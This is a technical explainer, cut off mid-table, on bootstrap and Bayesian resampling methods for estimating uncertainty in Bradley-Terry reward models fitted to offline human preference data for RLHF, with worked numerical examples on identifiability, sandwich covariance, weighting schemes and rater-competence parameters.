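# Bootstrap and resampling methods for uncertainty in reward learning from offline human preference data

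## Preference data, reward models and the uncertainty to be estimated

Reward learning from human preferences is a way to train AI systems on judgements that people find easier to make than to spell out as rules. Raters compare two outputs, usually two answers from a language model to the same prompt, and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each output a numerical score. They then train the language model further to produce outputs that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

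A reward model is an estimate, and a new batch of choices from the same raters would have produced a somewhat different one. Bootstrap and resampling methods are meant to estimate this uncertainty by refitting the model many times, each time with new random weights on the recorded choices, and measuring the spread of the fitted rewards. Many papers interpret that spread as a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over rewards that follows from a prior and the data. Judging that interpretation requires precise definitions of the data, the model and the uncertainty.

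### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

An offline preference dataset is a fixed set of output pairs, each labelled with the output a rater preferred. "Offline" means that data collection ends before learning starts, so the learner cannot request more comparisons. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) represent such a dataset as N triples, each containing two outputs and a label that is 0 if the rater prefers the first output and 1 otherwise. They assume that both outputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

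Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces where raters grade their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers then typically collapse into a binary label. The label is also only relative, so a rater can mark one answer to a factual question as better even when both are wrong. Comparisons are expensive, with Lambert's example of a smaller data vendor contract at about $500,000, so their number stays small relative to the range of text a language model can write.

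Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Agnihotri and colleagues add assumed parameters for the rater's competence to this formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its standard form to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its classical use for ranking players, the model gives each player a separate strength. A reward model instead uses one function of the prompt and answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry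 Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), existing theory for logistic regression with neural networks does not carry over directly to reward models, because a single network has to score both members of every pair.

A small example is enough to show most of the machinery. Suppose raters compared output A with output B 20 times and preferred A 14 times. Write θ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The likelihood, i.e. the probability of these labels given θ, is σ(θ)^14 × (1 − σ(θ))^6, and its negative logarithm is the log-loss:

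L(θ) = −14 log σ(θ) − 6 log(1 − σ(θ)) = 20 log(1 + e^θ) − 14θ

The slope of this function is 20σ(θ) − 14. It is zero when σ(θ) = 0.7, so the maximum-likelihood gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(14/6), about 0.85. The curvature there is 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2, and the standard error is one over its square root, about 0.49. The interval within two standard errors of the estimate runs from −0.13 to 1.82, or from 0.47 to 0.86 in probability. Because this interval includes a gap of zero, fourteen wins out of twenty are not quite enough to establish which output is better.

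With more than two outputs the simplest reward model is linear. Each output has a vector of features, in practice often the embedding that a language model computes for it, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(output), with θ now a vector of weights. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred output minus those of the rejected one. The log-loss becomes

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−θ·dᵢ))

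which is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. The 14-of-20 example is the case of a single feature in which A exceeds B by 1: fourteen of the dᵢ equal +1 and six equal −1. For a neural reward model the loss keeps this form, with the network's reward difference in place of θ·dᵢ.

### What the comparisons leave open

Only differences between rewards enter the loss, so adding 5 to every reward does not change the loss. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt does not change it either. Analysts fix these constants by convention, either setting one output's reward to zero or requiring the rewards to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does.

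The convention affects the apparent uncertainty. If B is fixed at zero, A has a reward of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.49, and B has no error. If the two must sum to zero, their rewards are 0.42 and −0.42, each with a standard error of 0.24. The difference between the rewards and its standard error are the same under both conventions. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, 2022) analyses the estimator under a class of such conventions, and Fang and colleagues cite it as favouring the sum-to-zero rule because that rule minimises variance. For reward models, it is safer to report uncertainty about differences in reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, shows that separately trained models can each add a different constant to their rewards, in which case the standard deviation across them partly measures the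 variation in those constants. To address this, it adds a term to the loss that keeps rewards near zero.

No convention can determine the reward of outputs unlike any that raters have compared. Suppose one feature counts the citations in an answer, and the two answers in every pair have equally many. That feature is then zero in every dᵢ, so its weight never enters the loss and the data are compatible with any value of it. An answer with many citations could therefore have almost any reward. More generally, if a direction v in weight space is orthogonal to every dᵢ, then θ and θ + cv have the same loss for every number c. If the loss is only nearly flat along v, the reward is almost as poorly determined.

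The same problem arises in classical ranking when the comparison graph is disconnected. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of players, the gap between the groups is arbitrary. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that learned rewards in RLHF support comparisons only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, bound the error in estimated reward differences. The bound shrinks as a quantity they call connectivity grows. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly the amount of variation in the least-covered direction. They fitted linear rewards to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The two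 safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test comparisons, and the rewards fitted to them reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP had much higher connectivity, and its reward reached 78.4% despite smaller reward margins. The reward fitted to UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82.2%.

That fits the theory, but the four datasets also differ in subject matter and raters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of coverage. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outscored HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of people. Mathematically, and regardless of this experiment, how well the data determine a reward difference varies between pairs of outputs, and a single accuracy figure does not show that variation.

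### Missing data and noisy choices

A prediction about a rater's next choice can be uncertain because the data say little about the reward, or because raters do not always choose alike even when the reward is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward that more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in individual choices, and it remains however many choices one records. *RewardUQ* separates them with a standard identity for the variance of a label:

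variance of the label = variance of σ(θ) over plausible θ + average of σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) over plausible θ

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is noise. For the twenty-first comparison of A with B, the noise term is roughly 0.2 and the epistemic term is about (0.21 × 0.49)², or 0.01. If A had won 1,400 of 2,000 comparisons, the noise term would have barely changed, but the epistemic term would have dropped to about 0.0001 and the standard error of the gap to 0.05.

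So noise dominates the forecast even with twenty comparisons, and a predicted probability is a poor guide to how well the reward is known. A single fitted reward function can give a probability of one half both for two outputs that raters have compared thousands of times and found equally good, and for two outputs with no relevant data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) therefore argue, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, for replacing the single score with a distribution over scores.

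The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, each output has a fixed reward and only the choice between outputs is random. Some other models treat each output's reward as random and learn its variance. Averaging over this randomness flattens the logistic curve, which moves the choice probabilities towards one half. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, treats the learned variance as ambiguity in the human data and uses "epistemic" only for a distribution over the reward model's weights. Resampling methods aim to estimate this epistemic uncertainty.

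Error from a wrong model belongs in neither category. Bradley-Terry rewards put all outputs in a single order, so they cannot represent raters who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley-Terry assumption held and by 6.6 points when it failed. The estimated rewards approached the same target in both cases. Epistemic uncertainty could therefore shrink towards zero even when the reward describes the raters badly.

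Within the model, epistemic uncertainty is the part that someone can act on. If the budget allows new comparisons, it helps determine which to collect. One more comparison of A with B would lower the standard error only from 0.49 to 0.48, whereas a pair that differs in citations would give the first information about that weight. In online learning, epistemic uncertainty guides exploration, since an output with an uncertain reward may be the best. It also gives grounds for caution when a developer optimises a language model against the reward, because optimisation tends to find outputs whose rewards are overestimated. A common precaution is to lower the reward where it is uncertain.

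### Prior, posterior and the need to approximate

Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over θ. The prior is this distribution before any comparisons are observed. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to integrate to one gives the posterior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the value of θ with the highest posterior density.

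Take a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ in each coordinate. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

L(θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2τ²)

The MAP estimate therefore minimises the log-loss plus a penalty on large weights, and anyone who trains a reward model with such a penalty is computing a MAP estimate. In the running example with τ = 1, the minimum satisfies 20σ(θ) − 14 + θ = 0, which gives θ ≈ 0.69 instead of 0.85.

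The prior also gives a finite estimate when maximum likelihood has none. If A had won all 20 comparisons, the log-loss would keep falling as θ grew, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate would exist, but the MAP estimate would be 2.13. More generally, according to Fang and colleagues, classical ranking has a finite maximum-likelihood solution only if, however the players are divided into two groups, each group contains a player who has beaten someone in the other.

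A MAP estimate is still one point, and the uncertainty lies in the shape of the posterior around it. For the example that posterior is

p(θ | data) ∝ e^(14θ) / (1 + e^θ)^20 × e^(−θ²/2)

The logarithm of the logistic likelihood is 14θ − 20 log(1 + e^θ), which approaches a straight line of slope 14 far to the left and one of slope −6 far to the right. Adding the quadratic log-prior does not give a quadratic, so the posterior is not Gaussian. It is lopsided, and its normalizing constant has no elementary formula. If the likelihood were Gaussian in θ, the posterior would also be Gaussian, with explicit formulas for its mean and variance.

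This problem arises even with a single comparison, where the constant is the average of σ(θ) over the Gaussian prior, known as the logistic-normal integral. Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, states that it has no closed form in general and gives exact values at certain points and series expansions elsewhere. If the prior is centred on zero, the average is one half by symmetry, but this doesn't help with 14 wins and 6 losses. *Certified minimax normal-scale mixtures for the logistic-normal integral* (2026) gives a closed-form approximation with a guaranteed error bound by replacing the logistic curve with a finite sum of normal curves.

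This matters little with one unknown, because a computer can evaluate the posterior at a hundred values of θ and add them up. With ten unknowns, the same grid has 10^20 points, and a linear reward on language-model embeddings can have thousands of weights. Agnihotri and colleagues note that both their posterior from offline preferences and its later updates are usually intractable unless the prior and likelihood match in form.

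An approximation has to replace the formula. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and matches its width to the curvature there. In the example this gives a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.43, but it ignores the posterior's skew. *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012) introduces an auxiliary random variable for each observation, chosen so that θ has a Gaussian distribution once those variables are known, and then draws the auxiliary variables and θ in turn. That sampler targets the exact posterior, but it needs a reward that is linear in θ. Resampling needs only a routine that fits the reward model, which developers already have, and enough computing power to run it many times on randomly reweighted comparisons.

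## The Bayesian bootstrap and when it resembles a posterior

Random reweighting was first used to estimate standard errors, without a prior or a posterior. A Bayesian version followed within two years, and by the early 1990s statisticians had extended it to the parameters of models such as Bradley-Terry.

### Efron's bootstrap

If raters could redo the whole set of comparisons many times, refitting the reward to each new dataset would show how much the estimate varies. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) proposed a way to approximate this with only one dataset. The method treats the n recorded observations as if they were the whole population, draws n of them at random with replacement, recomputes the estimate on this resample, and repeats. The spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the spread across real new datasets.

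A resample contains some comparisons twice or more and omits others. Drawing one is therefore the same as giving each comparison a random integer weight and minimising the weighted loss

L_w(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the log-loss of comparison i. Efron points out that these counts have a multinomial distribution with mean one.

His simplest example uses data made up of zeros and ones, which fits the 14-of-20 case. Each draw is a win for A with probability 0.7, so the share of wins in a resample has variance 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The reward gap is the log-odds of that share. Near 0.7, a small change in the share changes the gap by 1/0.21 times as much, so the gap's standard deviation is about 0.49, the same as the figure from the curvature of the log-loss. About one resample in 1,250 contains only wins, and no finite gap fits such a resample.

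This is a sampling distribution, which describes how the estimate would vary across datasets. It does not assign probabilities to the reward itself.

### Rubin's Bayesian version

Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, simulates a posterior distribution instead, using a procedure that is almost the same in practice. It replaces the integer counts with n continuous, non-negative weights that add up to one, with every such set of weights equally likely. The weights therefore follow the flat Dirichlet distribution, Dirichlet(1, ..., 1). Dividing each of n independent exponential random numbers with mean 1 by their total gives one draw from this distribution.

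Each set of weights now stands for one possible population. If a recorded comparison has a weight of 0.08, then 8% of comparisons in that population are like that one. Let F be the unknown distribution that produces the comparisons, covering both which pairs come up and how raters choose between them. Any quantity calculated from F, such as the probability that a rater prefers A to B, then has a posterior too.

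The prior behind this posterior is a limiting case of the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over whole distributions. It has a baseline distribution F₀ and a strength a, which works like a number of imaginary observations. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, a review of bootstrap methods, give the update. After n observations the posterior is another Dirichlet process, whose centre is

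(a F₀ + the n recorded observations) / (a + n)

As a approaches zero the baseline drops out, and what remains is a set of Dirichlet(1, ..., 1) weights on the recorded observations.

With one pair of outputs, there are only two possible observations, a win or a loss, so the total weight on the fourteen wins has a Beta(14, 6) distribution, with mean 0.70. A prior with positive weight adds to the counts, as *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* explains. For example, adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss would give Beta(15, 7), with mean 0.68.

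The limit is an odd statement of belief because it gives no probability to any comparison outside the dataset. Rubin warned that his method and Efron's both rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions", and that the results are generally sensitive to them. Ericson had already expressed reservations about such a rough prior in 1969, according to *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*. With preference data, every simulated population contains only the recorded pairs. This doesn't matter when A and B are the only outputs of interest, but for a language model almost every future pair is new, and its predicted reward depends on the features and form of the reward model as much as on the bootstrap weights.

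*Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) compares five approaches: classical standard errors, Efron's bootstrap, the exact posterior under a Dirichlet prior, Rubin's limiting case, and a Bayesian bootstrap that keeps a proper prior. All five tend to give the same inferences as the sample size grows, so the choice between them matters less.

### From populations to reward parameters

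Rubin's method produces draws of F, whereas a reward model needs draws of θ. Newton, in *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*, his 1991 doctoral thesis, extended the method to parametric models, and he and Adrian Raftery published the weighted likelihood bootstrap in 1994. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, set out the algorithm:

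1. Draw n weights from Dirichlet(1, ..., 1) and multiply them by n, so that their average is 1.
2. Find the θ that maximises the weighted likelihood, or equivalently minimises L_w(θ).
3. Record it, and repeat with new weights.

The draws are independent, so multiple computers can produce them in parallel. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to sample from a posterior, generates each draw from the previous one.

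In the running example, let W_A be the total weight on the fourteen wins and W_B the total on the six losses. The weighted loss is

L_w(θ) = −W_A log σ(θ) − W_B log(1 − σ(θ))

and its minimum is at θ = ln(W_A / W_B). There is no need to normalise the exponential weights first, because rescaling them all leaves the minimum where it is. Five draws gave these results:

| Draw | Weight on 14 wins | Weight on 6 losses | Refitted probability that A wins | Refitted gap |
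|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.76 | 4.31 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 12.32 | 7.37 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 16.64 | 4.32 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 11.11 | 10.36 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 15.79 | 4.38 | 0.78 | 1.28 |

In the fourth draw, the six losses had weights of 1.26, 0.72, 2.16, 1.74, 0.79 and 3.69, and their total was close to that of the fourteen wins. The five gaps have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.55. With unlimited draws, these figures would converge to 0.90 and 0.51. The middle 95% of the gaps would run from −0.05 to 1.94, and 3.2% would be negative.

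For a single pair, these draws come from an exact posterior. The refitted win probability π has the Beta(14, 6) distribution, with density proportional to π^13 (1 − π)^5. Changing variables from π to θ multiplies the density by π(1 − π), which gives

p(θ) ∝ e^(14θ) / (1 + e^θ)^20

This is the example's earlier posterior without its Gaussian factor, which is the posterior under a flat prior on the reward gap. The agreement fits a more general result that Lyddon and colleagues cite. Under certain conditions, the weighted likelihood bootstrap is especially close to the Bayesian posterior under the squared Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior is a standard default prior derived from the likelihood. For a win probability π, its square is proportional to 1/(π(1 − π)), which is flat in θ.

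When there is more than one pair, or when several pairs share features, the match is generally only approximate. The method also does not let the analyst choose a prior. Under the Gaussian prior with τ = 1, the Laplace approximation gave a gap of 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.43, well below the bootstrap's 0.90 and 0.51.

Newton and Raftery proposed correcting this by resampling the draws with importance weights, so that draws more probable under the target posterior appear more often. According to Lyddon and colleagues, this requires estimating the density of the bootstrap draws, which becomes hard even in moderate dimensions. A contributor to the *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery* also found it tricky to tell when the importance ratios are close enough for the method to be accurate.

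Lopes and colleagues tested a version of this correction on simulated skewed data with a correctly specified model. Its nominal 95% intervals for the mean contained the true value in 71% of datasets of 20 observations, but in only about a tenth of datasets of 1,000. They attribute this drop to the importance weights, which concentrated on a few draws as n grew. Those weights compared each draw's likelihood on the original data with its likelihood on the resample. Weights based on the actual density of the draws should have become more even with n, because under a correct model the draws and the posterior approach the same normal distribution. The drop in coverage is therefore evidence against that correction step, not against random reweighting itself. The later weighted Bayesian bootstrap (Newton, Polson and Xu, 2020) instead includes a penalty for the prior in the reweighted loss.

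### The sandwich covariance

With many comparisons, the spread of the refits has a simple formula. Let θ̂ be the original fit, gᵢ the gradient of comparison i's loss at θ̂, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss there. Suppose the weights have mean 1. At the refitted value θ_w the weighted gradients add up to zero, and a first-order expansion around θ̂ gives

0 ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ + H (θ_w − θ̂)

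Here H stands in for the weighted sum of second derivatives, which is close to it when n is large. Because θ̂ minimises the original loss, the unweighted gradients already add up to zero. Subtracting them and solving for the change in θ gives

θ_w − θ̂ ≈ −H⁻¹ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) gᵢ

The data are fixed, so the weights are the only random part. If they are independent with variance c², the covariance of the refits is

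Cov(θ_w) ≈ c² H⁻¹ G H⁻¹, where G = Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

Statisticians call H⁻¹GH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. If the weights have a mean other than one, dividing them all by that mean doesn't move the minimum, so c is the standard deviation of a weight divided by its mean (the coefficient of variation). Multinomial and Dirichlet weights are slightly correlated because their total is fixed, but this changes the result only by a factor that approaches one.

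Lyddon and colleagues prove the result for Dirichlet weights, where c approaches 1, showing that the refits tend to a normal distribution around θ̂ with the sandwich as covariance. *Generalized Bootstrap for Estimating Equations* (Chatterjee and Bose, 2005) proves the general version: once their deviations from the original estimate are divided by c, the refits scatter around that estimate as it scatters around the true value. The proof lets the number of parameters grow with the data, as long as it grows slowly enough.

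The expansion also assumes that all the refits stay near one minimum. Chatterjee and Bose reanalysed a chemical reaction model with four parameters and found that the refits clustered around two quite different solutions, with nearly equal losses of 3.23 and 3.26. A normal approximation at the better of the two would have missed the other.

For a Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in the features, let pᵢ be the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice that the rater actually made in comparison i. Then

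G = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)² dᵢdᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The first matrix depends on how surprising each recorded choice was, and the second on how much randomness the model expects. If the model is right, they agree on average. Suppose a rater prefers the first output with probability p. The squared surprise is (1 − p)² when that happens and p² otherwise, so its average is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

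With G ≈ H, the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹. In the running example, G = 14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7² = 4.2, which exactly equals the curvature, so the standard error is again 0.49.

H⁻¹ is also the covariance of the Bayesian posterior in large samples, by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. *Random weighting in LASSO regression* (2020) notes that Newton and Raftery's analysis leads to the same normal limit when the model is correct. The spread of the refits therefore approximates a posterior if the likelihood is right, the comparisons are independent, the data are plentiful, the prior is negligible and the weights have c = 1.

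The amount of data needed to make a prior negligible depends on the direction in weight space. The Gaussian prior with τ = 1 adds 1 to the curvature of the log-loss. With 14 wins out of 20, the log-loss curvature was 4.2, so the prior mattered. With 1,400 wins out of 2,000, it is 420, and the refits and the posterior both have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a feature never varies within a pair, the prior alone determines the posterior for its weight, however many comparisons there are.

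### When the likelihood is wrong

Suppose a reward is a single weight times one feature. Raters make 1,000 close comparisons, in which the two outputs differ by 1 on that feature, and 100 lopsided ones, in which they differ by 5. They choose the output with more of the feature 80% of the time in both groups. A Bradley-Terry model with this reward can't match 80% in both groups, because it makes the log-odds five times as large in the lopsided group. The best-fitting weight is 0.88, which predicts 71% for the close comparisons and 99% for the lopsided ones.

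At that fit H is 238 and G is 657. The usual posterior, with a negligible prior, has a standard deviation of 1/√238, or 0.065, while the refits have a standard deviation of √657/238, or 0.108. Most of the extra spread comes from the twenty lopsided comparisons in which raters chose the output with less of the feature. The fitted model gives those choices a probability near zero, and they contribute 488 of G's 657, so the refitted weight depends heavily on the random bootstrap weights those comparisons receive.

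The larger figure better describes how the estimate would vary if new raters judged the same mix of comparisons. The posterior is too narrow because Bayes' rule assumes the likelihood is correct. In other cases, the sandwich can be narrower than the posterior.

Both distributions centre on the best-fitting parameter, the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution F. Lyddon and colleagues give a new justification for the bootstrap based on this parameter. In Rubin's interpretation, each set of weights is a posterior draw of F, and refitting with those weights gives the best-fitting θ for that draw. The refits are therefore exact posterior draws of the best-fitting parameter under the Dirichlet process limit, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

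But the best-fitting parameter may not be what a developer wants to know. In the example, it would be 1.39 if all comparisons were close and 0.28 if all were lopsided. The 0.108 measures how precisely 1,100 comparisons determine the value 0.88 for a ten-to-one mix. It doesn't include the error from using that value on outputs that differ in some other way, and more refits wouldn't reveal that error.

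There are still reasons to prefer the wider spread. Lyddon and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Müller that, when the model is wrong, estimates from a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance have lower expected loss in large samples than estimates from the ordinary posterior. *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* (2021) draws on work by Fushiki to reach a similar conclusion about prediction, that averaging predictions over the bootstrap draws does better asymptotically than averaging them over the Bayesian posterior. Neither result guarantees an improvement in a small dataset.

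Since this justification never uses the fact that the loss is a log-likelihood, Lyddon and colleagues extend the method to any loss and call the result the loss-likelihood bootstrap. A developer could apply it to a reward model trained with a hinge loss, which penalises a pair only when the preferred output fails to win by a set margin. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves every refit unchanged. A posterior formed directly from the loss, by contrast, depends on its scale:

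p(θ | data) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w L(θ))

Here w sets how much each comparison counts. Lyddon and colleagues choose it so that the distribution carries as much information as the bootstrap in large samples, which with one parameter means w = H/G. In the example w is 0.36, so each comparison counts about a third as much as under the plain likelihood. The analyst can then include a prior and still keep the wider spread. If the loss is a correct log-likelihood up to a constant factor, this rule recovers the factor and so gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

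They tried both methods on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit customers, using a smoothed hinge loss to sort them into two classes by 24 attributes. The two distributions of the fitted weights looked well aligned, and classification errors were close to those of a standard support vector machine over 100 random splits. Since w is chosen to make the two distributions match in large samples, their agreement mainly shows that the large-sample formulas worked at this size. It provides little evidence about whether either distribution has the right width.

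The result is also a posterior only in a loose sense. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that updating through a loss is Bayesian belief updating only for the log-loss. For other losses, it treats the resulting distribution as a rule for choosing randomly among decisions.

### Multinomial, exponential and Bernoulli weights

The spread is proportional to c, so the distribution of the weights directly affects the reported uncertainty. Efron's counts have mean 1 and variance 1 − 1/n, so c² is almost 1. Exponential weights with mean 1 have variance 1, so c² = 1. Normalising them to sum to n gives the Dirichlet version, which has variance (n − 1)/(n + 1).

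Bernoulli(p) weights keep each comparison with probability p and drop it otherwise. Their mean is p and their variance is p(1 − p), so

c² = p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

This equals 1 only at p = 0.5. With larger p the refits share more of their data and differ less. Lopes and colleagues work out what such a mismatch does to intervals. If the refits have ρ times the correct variance, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value with probability 2Φ(1.96√ρ) − 1 in large samples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting ρ = c² gives the last column here:

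| Weights | Chance that a comparison gets zero weight | c² | Spread relative to the sandwich | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | about 0.37 | about 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Bernoulli, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Bernoulli, p = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Bernoulli, p = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 74% |

Lopes and colleagues tested the formula with Dirichlet weights whose parameter is ½ instead of 1, which doubles the variance. The formula predicts 99.4% coverage, and in their simulations with 50 or more observations, the intervals covered the true value between 98.6% and 99.6% of the time.

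The remedy is to divide each refit's distance from the original estimate by c, as in Chatterjee and Bose's theorem. With p = 0.75, this multiplies the distance by √3, about 1.73. Without the rescaling, raising p to keep more data in each refit shrinks the error bars even though the analyst has learned nothing more about the reward. Of the methods Chatterjee and Bose name, the closest to Bernoulli weighting is the delete-d jackknife, which drops exactly d observations at a time.

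Schemes with the same c can still differ in small samples. In the 14-of-20 example, Bernoulli weights with p = 0.5 drop all six losses in one refit out of 64, which makes the refitted gap infinite unless the loss function includes a penalty. Efron's counts drop all six in one refit out of 1,250, and exponential weights never do, since every comparison keeps some weight.

Multinomial and exponential weights otherwise perform similarly. Chatterjee and Bose simulated data from a logistic regression fitted to fumigant data with ten groups, so the likelihood was correctly specified. Across the groups, coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 92.8% to 97.0% with multinomial weights and from 91.9% to 97.2% with exponential weights, and the intervals had almost the same length.

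Less variable weights did better in another of their simulations, which used a short time series with noise that alternated between small and large. The true variance, scaled by sample size, was about 0.11. With only 15 observations, multinomial weights gave an average estimate of 0.56. Weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, with the spread rescaled to compensate for their small variance, gave 0.13. With 50 observations, the average was 0.16 for multinomial weights and 0.12 for uniform weights.

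## Rater competence as an assumption in the likelihood

The examples so far assumed that raters choose according to the true reward and that the logistic curve has a slope of 1. The published resampling algorithms for preference data relax both assumptions with two parameters for the rater's competence. Because these parameters are part of the likelihood, they affect the posterior that the refits are meant to approximate, but putting random weights on the comparisons does not test the parameters.

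### Deliberateness and knowledgeability

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, introduced both parameters for demonstrations, which are records of an expert choosing from a whole menu of actions, together with the numerical reward each choice earned. The expert does not know the true reward vector θ and acts on an estimate of it, ϑ, which has the distribution

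ϑ ~ N(θ, I/λ²)

Each coordinate of ϑ therefore has an independent error with standard deviation 1/λ. The probability that the expert picks action a is

exp(β ϑ·φ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β ϑ·φ(b))

where the sum runs over the whole menu. Hao and colleagues call β the expert's deliberateness and λ the expert's knowledgeability. Agnihotri and colleagues carried the model over to preferences by cutting the menu to two outputs:

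P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ϑ·(φ(A) − φ(B)))

A rater with β = 0 chooses between the two outputs with equal probability. As β grows, the rater more reliably picks the output that ϑ ranks higher, and as λ grows, ϑ approaches θ. The standard Bradley-Terry model is the case where β = 1 and λ is infinite. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rater model for comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

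The noise that β controls is new in every comparison, whereas the rater's error about θ stays the same throughout. Suppose A is truly better by 0.5 on a single feature and λ = 2. The rater's estimate of the gap then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so there is a 16% chance that the rater believes B is better. A rater who believes this and is highly deliberate (very large β) will choose B every time, and the data will look perfectly consistent even though the choices are wrong. In Hao and colleagues' theoretical bound on an online learner's losses, the penalty for imperfect knowledge grows exponentially with the ratio β/λ.

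### Only the product of β and the reward affects the labels

Take a fully knowledgeable rater first, so that ϑ = θ. The log-loss of comparison i is then

log(1 + exp(−β θ·dᵢ))

Doubling β and halving θ leaves the likelihood of every comparison unchanged, so it is impossible to distinguish a careful rater who sees small differences in reward from a careless rater who sees large ones, regardless of the number of labels.

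In the 14-of-20 example, the data determine βθ, whose maximum-likelihood value is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.49. An analyst who assumes β = 10 reports a gap of 0.085 ± 0.049, and one who assumes β = 0.1 reports 8.5 ± 4.9. The estimate is 1.74 standard errors from zero either way. The same holds for the bootstrap, where each refit becomes

θ = ln(W_A / W_B) / β

so β divides every draw by the same number. About 3.2% of the draws are negative whatever β is. With many outputs, the ranking within each draw doesn't change either, and neither does the fraction of draws that put a given output first. If the only purpose of the reward model is to rank outputs, and the fit has no penalty, the analyst can leave β at 1.

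### What gives β its effect

This changes once something else in the calculation has a fixed scale. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 makes a gap of 8.5 nearly impossible, while a gap of 0.085 is quite ordinary. Adding this prior to the log-loss gives

20 log(1 + e^(βθ)) − 14βθ + θ²/2

The minimum is where β(20σ(βθ) − 14) + θ = 0, and the curvature there is 20β²σ(βθ)(1 − σ(βθ)) + 1. The Laplace approximation then gives the third column of the table below.

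Numerical scores also have a fixed scale. Agnihotri and colleagues combine offline preferences with scores that arrive later, and assume that each score equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise. Suppose A and B each receive ten scores with noise of standard deviation 1, and A averages 0.5 less than B. The scores then favour B, with a standard error of 0.45 on the difference, while the comparisons favour A.

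| Assumed β | Comparisons only | With N(0,1) prior | With prior and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 ± 4.9 | 0.38 ± 0.98 | −0.35 ± 0.41 |
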